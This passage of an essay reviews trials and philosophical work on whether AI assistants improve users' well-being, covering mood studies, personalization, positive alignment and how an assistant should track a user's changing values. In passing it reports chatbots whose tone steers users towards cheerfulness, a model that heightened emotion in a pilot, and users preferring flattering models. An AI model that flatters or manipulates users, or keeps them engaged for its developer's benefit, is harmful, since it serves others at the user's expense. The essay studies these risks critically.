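The well-being score combined ten questionnaires. Most ask about mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and feelings at work, though one covers social life and others ask about well-being more generally. A hedonist would be fairly satisfied with the score, apart from the short follow-up, but an objective list theorist would object that it leaves out knowledge and achievement. Suppose the assistant had persuaded Mara to start a difficult course in hospital management. Three weeks later she might be tired, anxious and sleeping badly, and her score would fall even if the course was one of the best things she ever did. Her score might have risen if the assistant had talked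 her out of the course.

The trial is therefore good evidence that one conversation about a problem does not make people feel any better within a month than a chat about hobbies does. It is much weaker evidence about whether the advice was good for them.

### Shorter, longer and newer trials

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the trial. In this study, 334 people discussed emotional topics with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, while another 193 wrote short journal entries about the same topics. Immediately afterwards, both groups rated how happy they were from 0 to 100. The chatbot group was happier after nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was largest for unpleasant ones such as guilt and depression.

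The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Heffner and colleagues compared talking about an unhappy subject with writing about it, whereas the AI Security Institute compared talking about a problem with talking about something enjoyable. Someone who feels guilty may be happier talking to a chatbot about the guilt than writing about it, and happier still talking about a subject they enjoy, such as football.

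The chatbot users in the happiness study were also older than the journal writers (45 versus 37 on average) and less likely to be women (43% versus 62%). The main results held when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and depression. The first messages people wrote to the chatbot were about as long and as cheerful as the journal entries, so the difference in results probably came from what the chatbot wrote back.

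The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of cases. On unpleasant topics, users gradually took on that tone. Heffner and colleagues could predict users' happiness from how much more positive the users' messages were than expected, with the first and last messages mattering most. They recognise that a chatbot that steers people towards cheerful subjects might distract them from working through a problem. Their study can't show whether this happened, because it ended with the last conversation. If Mara felt happier after ten minutes with the chatbot, she might have come to understand her situation better or merely stopped thinking about it.

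A longer trial, which ran for six weeks in autumn 2024, tested a purpose-built app called Flourish. Its chatbot, Sunnie, talks with users about their mood and suggests activities, such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American undergraduates to either get access to the app or go on a waiting list.

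By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose. Their scores for mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships) held steady, while the other group's declined. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings in general.

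These measures cover more of a typical objective list than the AI Security Institute's score does, and the app encouraged students to do things with other people. That may be why it helped where a single conversation had not. But some of the benefit may have come from expectations, since students with a new app may expect to improve and students on a waiting list know they are missing something. The effects were also small, and none of the eleven main comparisons would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, although such a correction is harsh when outcomes overlap this much. Two authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. An independent trial that gave the comparison group an ordinary chatbot would be much more informative.

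In the most recent trial, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of giving an assistant more information about its user. They recruited 992 people to talk to a language model about relationship topics, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a description of the participant that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire. The rest talked to a model that had no information about them. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

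Repeated use affected how close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personal information did. The kind of personal information had some effect on how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. So a developer who saw Mara growing attached to an assistant after a week couldn't conclude that its information about her was the reason, because she might just have got used to it.

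The trial had five research questions, none of them about whether participants ended up better off. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. In that trial, access to earlier conversations made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, but had no effect on their social and emotional health. The AI Security Institute did find a small benefit from personal information after two to three weeks. So far, there is little evidence that an assistant does people more good by knowing more about them.

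### Flourishing on the user's own terms

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report from Google DeepMind by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, has a chapter on users' well-being. It treats aligning an assistant as balancing four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. On this view, an assistant can fail Mara by serving its developer at her expense, for example by keeping her talking when she would be better off asleep.

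Laukkonen and colleagues argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as twentieth-century psychology concentrated on mental illness. An assistant that avoids every listed harm may still be of little use to anyone. They propose that developers also aim for what they call positive alignment, which means building systems that remain safe and actively support human and ecological flourishing. Some of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper sets out their own views, not their employers' policies.

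They mention health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, but don't offer a single definition of flourishing. They say that what makes up a good life can vary with culture, circumstances and a person's stage of development. They want flourishing to be "user-authored", so that people and communities decide what a system should help them achieve.

They see that their own proposal could become paternalistic. An assistant meant to help people flourish could contain hidden assumptions about the good life and press users towards a few approved values while presenting this as kindness. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help her act in line with her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. A user who just wants an assistant that follows instructions should be able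 to have one.

Letting users choose the goals that an AI assistant guides them towards is a sensible way to divide responsibility. If Mara asks an assistant to stop her from working every weekend, it isn't paternalistic for it to remind her on Saturday morning. But she can only authorise guidance towards goals she can state, and she may not have worked out what she wants from her life as a whole. If she asks the assistant to help her flourish, it has to decide what that means for her, and its guidance again depends on its developer's assumptions.

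Most people never change a program's settings. Mara's default assistant will reflect somebody's view of what is good for her, just as a canteen manager has to put something at the front of the counter. Laukkonen and colleagues want many institutions to oversee these systems so that no single company's view prevails. That would give Mara more assistants to choose from, but she would still need to know what she wanted before she could choose one.

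### Present values or original ones

Consent given at one time can also conflict with what the person wants later. Suppose Mara tells her assistant in January that she wants to be a daughter who is there for her father, and asks it to hold her to this. In June a job comes up, and she says her career matters more to her now. The assistant has to decide which of these to follow, a difficulty Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. If it "drops anchor", it sticks to the values she started with and could miss a real change in her. If it "chases the horizon", it adopts whatever she values at the moment and could help her make excuses.

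Lang imagines an assistant that keeps two descriptions of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she wishes to be. Its advice aims to narrow the gap between them. In his example, the user is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her a meat dish. The assistant reminds her of the strict vegetarian she hopes to become, and she replies that this isn't who she wants to be. There are three possible explanations:

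1. The assistant's description of her was wrong from the start.
2. The description was right, but her values have changed.
3. She still holds the value and denies it, either because she doesn't know herself well or because living up to it is hard.

If she is honest and knows herself, what she says will usually show which of the first two cases applies. "I never cared about that" suggests a bad description, and "I no longer care about that" suggests a change. In the third case she says one of these things but is insincere or mistaken.

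Lang borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard to recognise the third case. Sometimes two desires conflict only because there isn't time for both, as when a visitor has one day in a town and would enjoy both a hike and a concert. In other cases the desires oppose each other directly. The vegetarian believes on reflection that her pleasure in meat should count for nothing, yet she is still tempted by it. Lang thinks an assistant needs to suspect weakness of will only in conflicts of this second kind.

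By that test, Mara's assistant should mostly take her at her word. She can value both her father and her career without contradiction, but she can't have as much of both as she wants. A shift towards her career might show that she has reconsidered how much each matters. It would look more like an excuse if she thought ambition was selfish and had begun to deny ever thinking so.

In the second kind of conflict, Lang thinks the assistant should side by default with the view the person endorses on reflection. He allows exceptions because of cases like Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. An assistant that held Huck to his stated values would have told him to turn Jim in.

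### Reasoning together

Lang proposes that the assistant and the user reason together, which he calls co-reasoning. The assistant asks the user whether she used to hold the value, what she felt when it gave its advice, and what has changed. If it doubts her answer, it has to be able to say why. She has to show that her new values really are hers, but not that they are correct. The more sudden, important and unexplained the change, the more explanation the assistant asks for. It never overrules her decision, and if they can't settle the matter, it leaves its description of her unchanged until it learns more.

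This is roughly what a good friend would do, and a conversation like this could help Mara whatever she decided. But people often can't explain why their values have changed. After a friend's death, Mara might care less about her career without being able to give an argument for the change. Lang accepts that Mara may not find an answer by looking inward. If the assistant then keeps its old description of her, its advice may rest on values she no longer holds. It would do better to tell her that it has two descriptions of her and say what follows from each. If assistants waited for an explanation, people who are good at explaining themselves would get up-to-date advice sooner than people who aren't. Lang leaves the design of assistants for people with little self-insight to further work.

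An assistant might also change the values it is supposed to describe. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so if one told Mara that deep down she puts family first, she might believe it and start to live that way. Lang suggests that assistants should by default influence people as little as possible. He adds that advertisers, friends and political campaigns already influence our values, often without our consent. But Mara knows that an advertiser wants to sell her something, and she is likely to be less guarded when a program tells her what she herself wants.

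Lang also considers users with bad aims, such as someone who wants to sterilise disabled people by force. Developers could block the worst aims, as they do now, and he expects that bad values tend not to survive honest self-examination. That may be too hopeful, since people can examine their prejudices and come away with better arguments for them. Milder aims are harder cases when the concern is the user's own well-being. If a teenager wants above all to be famous online, Lang's assistant would tell her only what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, not whether fame is good for her. An objective list theorist would think this leaves out the most important part of the advice.

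Lang assumes that people will choose these assistants freely in a market, so assistants that co-reason would also have to compete with ones that flatter. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the model that took their side. A company might therefore lose users by selling an assistant that asks Mara whether she is making excuses. Some people pay personal trainers to be strict with them, so there may be customers for such an assistant, but they will mostly be people who already know they need one.

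### Choices an assistant cannot settle

Villiger asks how far even an ideal AI, one that draws correct conclusions from all the relevant data, could help someone choose rationally. It could make easy choices quicker and more accurate by finding options, estimating probabilities and predicting what the person will like. If two options are on a par, in Chang's sense, no further information will make one better, but talking to an assistant might help a person commit to one. In a transformative choice, he argues, AI can't supply the knowledge she lacks, because the data it would need about her future values do not exist.

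This is true of data about Mara herself, since nobody has observed her as a manager. Other people's reports can still be some evidence, as Pettigrew argued about parenthood. An assistant could compare the experiences of far more former nurses than Mara could call, but it would need to know who they were, what they had valued before they changed jobs and how they felt some years later. Companies aren't collecting that information if they record only whether a user liked an answer or came back the next day.
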